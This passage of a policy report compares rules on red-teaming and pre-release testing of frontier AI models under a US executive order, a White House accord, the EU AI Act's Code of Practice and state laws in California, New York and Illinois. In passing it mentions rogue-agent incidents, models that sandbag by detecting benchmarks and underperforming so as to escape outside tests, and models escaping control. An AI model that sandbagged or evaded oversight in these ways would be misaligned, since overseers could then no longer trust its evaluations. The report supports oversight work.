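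If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The public may wait longer, though some news reports describe the 30 days as a window before public release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026). Thirty calendar days include 20 to 22 working days, which would meet the 20-day standard for evaluating a substantially new system. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that allowed three days would also comply with the order.

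The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a similar tool. Early access is also commercially valuable, and the order contains no criteria for choosing who gets it.

The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence, permit or clearance to release a model. It doesn't specify what happens if the government's tests go badly. Officials could ask for a delay or stronger safeguards, but the order wouldn't require the developer to agree.

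The Congressional Research Service says government review could reveal vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model earlier. It also says the review could miss something if a major developer does not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Companies that do take part may face more probing questions about their training data, model architecture and red-team results. If the government collects sensitive details about many models in one place, that collection becomes a target for hackers.

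### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but released none of it. According to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. At a briefing on 4 August, officials told a few technology companies that the framework would stay private. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen it by then. Constantin reports that they had reviewed a draft, but in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans said the three companies had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

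Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefing. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applies to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The framework is most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to take part. Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

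The framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download. AFP's report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, suggests that the aim was to help the United States compete with China, whose developers offer strong open models. The aim is understandable, but testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. If testers find a problem after launch, the developer of a closed model can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

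The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. The framework does not appear to have been published since. The known case is GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted the model and called the process "productive". Customers can learn from his remark that officials tested the model, but not what they found.

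Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because it keeps the questions out of training data and doesn't show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Neither reason applies to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens to the results. People familiar with the August briefing told Semafor that companies left out of it may not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption makes this less of a handicap for now, but those developers can't check its limits.

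### How voluntary a request is

The government influenced releases before the framework existed, most clearly when it asked OpenAI for the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework. Given the timing, these were probably the GPT-5.6 models.

OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. But that summer the administration had used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5, so a developer had reason to take an informal request seriously. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. According to the analysis on Mondaq, participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds.

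Both critics and supporters of regulation have grounds to dislike this arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants a predictable process set out in law. He argues that a voluntary framework covering only closed models concentrates the uncertainty on a handful of companies. Under a statute, companies would know in advance what officials could demand and could challenge any demand that went further.

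### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving rogue agents, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It differs from the June order in being mainly about how companies check themselves. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four measures:

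- **Internal controls:** monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and preventing it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** checking that the controls work and fixing any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator:** assessing independently whether the controls work.
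- **A board committee:** overseeing the work and receiving reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and because it covers models during training. It would also apply to the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which a test of hacking ability alone might miss. But none of the four measures specifically requires red teaming, and none requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

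Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what the accord contains. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, sees a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including in safety.

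Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) raises a concern about competition law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Companies might therefore be cautious about agreeing on a common standard for red teaming.

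At first the accord had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and announced the following dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
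| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may first have to assess controls that have no agreed standard. The companies also set the standards themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working in-house, and may argue that these satisfy the commitment. If so, the accord would change more at companies such as Nvidia and Meta, which have no comparable public arrangement.

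### Whether testing should be compulsory

OpenAI moved over the summer from supporting a voluntary system to asking for a binding one. In June its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the executive order an important step and said democratic institutions should continue to develop safety frameworks (Fortune, 2026). By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters was reporting that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. The company had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

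The argument for mandatory testing is that a careful company loses time to a rival that tests less, and applying the same rule to everyone removes that disadvantage. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such a rule. It already pays for extensive testing, which a smaller competitor might struggle to afford, and one national rule would be simpler than many state laws. These interests are a reason to examine which companies a proposed rule would cover and what it would cost them, though they don't make the argument wrong.

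The administration opposes a mandatory system. The June order describes American policy as a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump has said he doesn't want to restrict companies so much that the United States falls behind China. This argument has some force against a slow licensing process, but less against a requirement to report test results, which wouldn't delay a launch. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

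The Congressional Research Service mentions two proposals in Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft covers transparency and security testing. Crowell & Moring describes a third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation.

### Who should control the government's tests

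Compulsory testing would give the government's testers more power, and their independence is in doubt. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. A government could also misuse testing to delay a company it dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

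Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The claim about reporting lines rests on anonymous sources, and the Associated Press describes no case in which the White House changed a result. But the centre no longer publishes its reports on models, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if that happened. Publishing the reports would protect against interference better than changing the reporting line alone, because readers could compare the government's findings with those of the developer and UK AISI.

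The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the June order while keeping it voluntary. Under the order, the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The first change would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they have no stake in whether a model qualifies because they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

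However, the centres are more independent of developers than of the government. Several work mainly for the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark, but might be reluctant to challenge a decision that their main client wanted. The federation acknowledges that another assessor adds time and cost, but thinks existing contracts make this manageable. With at most 30 days available, the assessors would need to review the benchmark in advance rather than wait for each new model.

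Under the second change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a local water company could then see whether it qualifies for early access, and a company that officials rejected could cite the criteria in an appeal. Published criteria would also make political favouritism easier to detect. Unlike the benchmark questions, they would reveal little that could help an attacker, so this is the easier of the two proposals to adopt.

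## Adversarial testing under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable AI models to red-team them. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission explains that this applies wherever the company is based. The Act describes the testing in a single clause, and most of the method is in a voluntary Code of Practice.

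### Which models the duty covers

The adversarial testing duty applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

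Those criteria are hard to apply to a model that is still in training, so the law also sets a threshold for training compute. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter of the model and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the main one in Biden's 2023 order, so it covers smaller models. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the same figure in the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, and the Commission must change it when technical progress makes that necessary.

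To contest the presumption, a company has to show from the model's capabilities that the model carries no systemic risk despite the computing power, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the computing threshold as carrying systemic risk. It considers the model's size, training data, computing power, number of users and access to tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. A fairly small model could therefore qualify if millions of people used it as an agent. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission has to publish a list of the models it classifies this way and keep it up to date.

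### What the Act itself requires

activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the clause on testing. Companies must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The purpose is to identify systemic risks and mitigate them, so a company that finds a dangerous jailbreak and files it away has done only part of what the clause asks. The clause gives no minimum duration, number of attempts or passing score.

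The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires the company to describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. "Where applicable", the company must also describe in detail the measures it took for "internal and/or external adversarial testing". Article 55 already makes adversarial testing compulsory for these models, so "where applicable" can hardly make it optional. The phrase "and/or" appears to let a company rely on its own staff for the testing, although the Code of Practice is stricter on this point.

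Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance and promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this benefit a presumption of conformity. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in the chapter itself (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company can't end an investigation just by pointing to its signature.

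### Testing the model and its safeguards

A signatory must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks. Companies have less freedom under these requirements than under their own safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentioned no manipulation tests, but OpenAI must assess that risk as a signatory.

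The company runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points during development, then a full assessment before release. The Code lists red teaming as an example of an evaluation method, along with benchmarks and uplift studies. It also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. This goes well beyond what companies had promised in the safety frameworks that SaferAI reviewed.

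Testers also have to try as hard as the attackers they are worried about. If the company's threat scenario involves a skilled team with its own software, typing questions into a chat window isn't enough. Testers must use techniques that reduce the risk of sandbagging and test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in use. The results should be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. The Code mentions large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as ways to show this, but doesn't prescribe a sample size.

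The more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must attack them. Suppose one company's model contains little information about pathogens, while another's contains a great deal and has a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. The second company needs much more jailbreak testing in biology, because its case for release depends on the classifier working. Each company must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. For a model that anyone can download, the tests should include fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its safeguards.

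The company may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, for example in case its testers underestimated the model. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule is less strict than it appears, though it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it is still bound by this commitment even though it dropped its own pledge to pause.

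### Outside evaluators and the time they get

Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model before release. An independent evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. A fee doesn't obviously create dependence if the evaluator has many clients. Accenture fits the definition less easily because it has a joint business with Anthropic. METR has no such tie, so it is a safer choice.

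A company can release a model without an outside evaluation only if it shows that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early for an evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. It then has to treat the lack of outside testing as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also explain in its Model Report why the exception applied.

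Evaluators need enough time to design or adapt their tests, run them, fix errors and analyse the results. The Code of Practice gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, for both internal and external teams. A shorter test isn't automatically a breach, but a company that allows much less time should be able to explain why.

Several published test periods are hard to reconcile with that figure. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, could reply that these evaluators reused existing tests, that other evaluators had longer, or that the companies had given access to earlier versions of the models. Those answers are reasonable if true, and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can ask for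 the records.

After launch, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the exemption for similar models. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Pre-release testers don't get the same protection, so publication terms like those in OpenAI's contracts can still bind them.

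### The exemption for similar models

Companies release small updates often, and a full outside evaluation of each one would take testers away from riskier models. The Code therefore requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time.

The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have already been on the market when the Code was published. The company must also know the model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company usually can't use a rival's model as the reference, because doing so requires information such as that model's parameters.

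The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

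GPT-6.2 Astra shows how these conditions could apply, whether or not OpenAI tried to use the exemption. The model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on biology tests, which could satisfy the benchmark condition for biological weapons. But early tests found it less resistant to jailbreaks, and weaker safeguards could rule out the exemption even if the model's knowledge had not increased. The case for an exemption would be even weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI rated the model High for AI self-improvement and had placed its predecessor below that level.

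The exemption's weakness is that the company makes the comparison itself, using quick benchmarks. If a model detects those benchmarks and underperforms on them, it might be exempted from the outside tests most likely to expose the problem. The company must still justify the comparison in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

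### The Model Report and its deadlines

In the Model Report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how testers ran and scored each evaluation and drew out the model's full capabilities. Where possible, testers compare the model's performance with that of people. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.

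For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These make it harder for a company to show only flattering examples, and officials can use them to check whether a grader's judgements seem sensible. But they are likely to miss rare failures. If 1 per cent of attempts produced a dangerous answer, five random samples would have a 4.9 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.99^5). The company therefore has to add any transcript that matters for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

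The company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe the access and resources it gave them. Evaluators may instead send that description directly to the AI Office, which is useful when they disagree with the company about how much time they had.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the company's safety framework | Within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least 2 weeks before release |
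| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within 5 business days of approving it |
| Send the Model Report | By release |
| Send a delayed Model Report | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Send an updated Model Report | Within 5 business days of approving the update |
| Update the report on the company's most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
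| Keep the technical documentation | At least 10 years after release |

The AI Office doesn't approve the model, and a company can send it the report on launch day. If the company delays the full report, it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim version doesn't have to include the detailed test results, so officials might not see those until three working weeks after the public has started using the model.

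If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the original reasons for release, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model hasn't changed, if the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. Serious incidents have separate, shorter reporting deadlines.

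The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and the company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A similarly safe model doesn't need a summary.

### How a Model Report differs from a system card

A company could use much of the same material in a system card and a Model Report, but the two documents have different readers, and the company has less control over what goes into the Model Report.

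| | Model Report | Public system card |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Subject | Systemic risks and how the company manages them | Often also performance, everyday harms and reliability |
| Test results | All those relevant to systemic risk | Those the company chooses to publish |
| Examples | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Chosen by the company, if it gives any |
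| Outside testing | Available reports, access given, and a reason if there was none | Often the company's summary |
| Redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Up to the company, within any contract or law |
| Updates | Required when the reasons for release no longer hold | Varies by company |

The Model Report fills several gaps that Reed and colleagues found in three system cards from 2025. The Code requires it to include example inputs and outputs and an account of elicitation. The company must also list conditions that would undermine its reasoning. This comes close to stating what evidence would change its conclusion, although the conditions needn't be test scores fixed before testing.

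The AI Office receives Model Reports in confidence, so customers can't use them to choose between products. A developer that publishes a short system card may therefore have submitted a thorough Model Report, and outsiders have no direct way to find out. Mistral, for example, got an F for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute but has signed the Code, so the AI Office may know more about its testing than the institute's graders did.

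*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. Such comparisons can show what companies already say they do, but not whether a confidential report meets the Code's final text.

### Companies that have not signed

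In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not listed, though the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had therefore accepted the Code's rules on red teaming.

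xAI's partial signature makes little difference to its red-team records. As ETO's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* shows, the extra documentation for models with systemic risk belongs to the safety chapter, even though the Transparency chapter covers other technical documentation. xAI has to demonstrate compliance with its transparency and copyright duties by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

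A company that hasn't signed the safety chapter must still conduct and document adversarial testing if its model carries systemic risk, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own method satisfies the law. Meta, for example, could present the work of the eight outside groups that tested Muse Spark. It could also argue that the Act doesn't name manipulation as a risk every company must assess, an argument that signatories have given up. Companies that use their own methods have less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

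### What the Commission can do

For the first year, companies had duties that the European Commission couldn't enforce. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, as it had announced. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers, meant to be used in order of severity.

The AI Office can start by asking for documents, including Model Reports. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Officials who doubt a reported jailbreak rate could therefore have the attacks rerun. This power to test is the clearest difference from Britain and the United States, where government testers depend on a company's consent.

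The last power is to request changes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, add safeguards where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires intent or negligence for a fine, and its grounds include breaking the Act's rules, supplying misleading information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. A company could therefore be fined for giving a false account of its red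 teaming even if the model had harmed nobody.

Much of this supervision can happen out of public view because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send to the AI Office. Officials and a company could argue for months about a set of jailbreak tests without customers learning what either had found.

### Whether the duty is too vague

Article 55 doesn't specify how much red teaming is enough. A company could run 300 attacks or 300,000 and claim in either case to have conducted adversarial testing. A careful company may therefore spend money on tests the Commission considers unnecessary. The Commission, in turn, would have to show that a careless company's testing fell short of an unwritten standard.

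The Code removes only part of the uncertainty. Many of its requirements depend on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art", and it gives the 20 business days only as an example. It defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company that copies its competitors might still fall short.

But specifying exact methods in the Act could have made the testing worse, because attack methods change within months. If the Act had required a low success rate against a fixed set of jailbreaks, developers could have trained against that set and met the requirement with a model that was still vulnerable to new attacks. Changing an EU law takes much longer than changing a test. A code of practice is easier to revise, and companies can already use a different method if the results are at least as good.

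That is a strong argument for keeping attack methods out of the Act, but a weaker one for leaving the reporting requirements general. Details such as the number of tries at each target and the grader's error rate will remain useful whatever the attack. The Code's general requirement to describe how testers ran and scored an evaluation could cover these details, but a company might reasonably read it more narrowly. The AI Office already chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. It could use the taskforce to settle which details the Code requires and publish the answer, so that Meta and the other companies outside the Code would also know what they have to match.

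## Legal duties in US states, China and South Korea

The US states that regulate frontier AI require developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but let them choose the tests, whereas the EU requires developers to run adversarial tests on their most capable models. Illinois will also require an annual audit. China's national standard sets pass marks for a service's answers. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to plan for and manage the risks.

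### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

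A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards, and manages the risks of using its models internally. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

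The wording about evaluators requires little of companies. A company doesn't have to name its outside evaluators or state how long they had and which version they tested, so a developer that gave them three days could publish the same sentence as one that gave them three months. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

SB 53 does not require red teaming or use the term. But the law penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise to red-team becomes enforceable. Suppose one company promises in its framework to allow four weeks of external red teaming before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both allow only one week of red teaming, only the first has clearly broken the law. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. They can also weaken a framework, as long as they publish the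 new version with a justification within 30 days.

Much of what a system card contains falls outside the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A prompt injection that leaks one customer's files wouldn't normally qualify. Dangerous information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form wouldn't either, so when red-teamers measure uplift by comparing a model with existing tools, the results have some legal relevance.

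Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's own red team had found a serious universal jailbreak and its system card reported only outside testers' favorable results, the state could argue that the card was misleading. Companies can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

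The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must still publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, but the penalty clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

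SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which could include in-house red-teamers. A developer can't punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The protection doesn't extend to reports made to outside evaluators, which could matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in October 2026.

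### Whether disclosure is enough

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for lacking a strong requirement for outside verification. It cites a report on frontier AI policy that California's governor commissioned. That report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public knows, as tobacco companies did.

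The objection is sound, since a false summary is hard to detect without access to the tests behind it. But disclosure rules prevent some of the failures of 2025, such as the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for Grok 4. A large developer that did the same today with a model above the compute threshold would break the law. Calling the release a preview, as Google did, wouldn't exempt the developer, because SB 53 applies whenever a developer makes a model available to others for use. The main exception is access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so developers don't have to publish a report before giving red-teamers access.

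### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of SB 53 and, like SB 53, doesn't require red teaming. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, requires the same kind of framework and transparency report, and uses the same phrase about third-party evaluators.

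New York's requirements for the framework are slightly stricter than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework that says only that the developer uses outside testers where appropriate would be harder to defend in New York.

The larger difference is that New York is creating a specialised regulatory office within its Department of Financial Services. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's ownership and contact details. Filing it is closer to registering than to obtaining a licence, because the office does not have to approve the model or examine its tests.

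The office can also write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements that serve the Act's purpose. It could use this power to ask for details the Act omits, such as how many attempts attackers made and which safeguards were on, and to update its requirements as testing methods change without another vote by the legislature.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to file the disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, owes $1,000 a day. After a year it would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs, which is a small sum for a company of this size. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

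### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require someone outside the company to check compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in early July 2026. The audit requirement distinguishes it from the laws in California and New York, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

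An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in places from the signed Act, describes how the audit would work. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees all material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

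Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having outsiders attack its safeguards before every release, and the auditor finds contracts and reports for three releases but nothing for a fourth. The audit report would have to describe this deviation if it was material, give the developer's explanation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

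The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. The bill does not require the auditor to rerun a jailbreak or regrade a transcript. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore get a cleaner audit than one that promised much more. Comparing the audit report with the framework helps readers judge how reassuring a clean result is.

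The rule on financial interests might not exclude an auditor with close commercial ties to the developer, because a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic isn't necessarily a financial interest "in the other party".

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Like its counterparts, it requires summaries of risk assessments rather than red teaming, but the summaries must be machine-readable. That would make it easier to compare reports on many models if developers used similar categories.

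### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 regulates organisations that check AI systems but does not require developers to hire them. Governor Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models and systems. These organisations must meet requirements on matters such as expertise.

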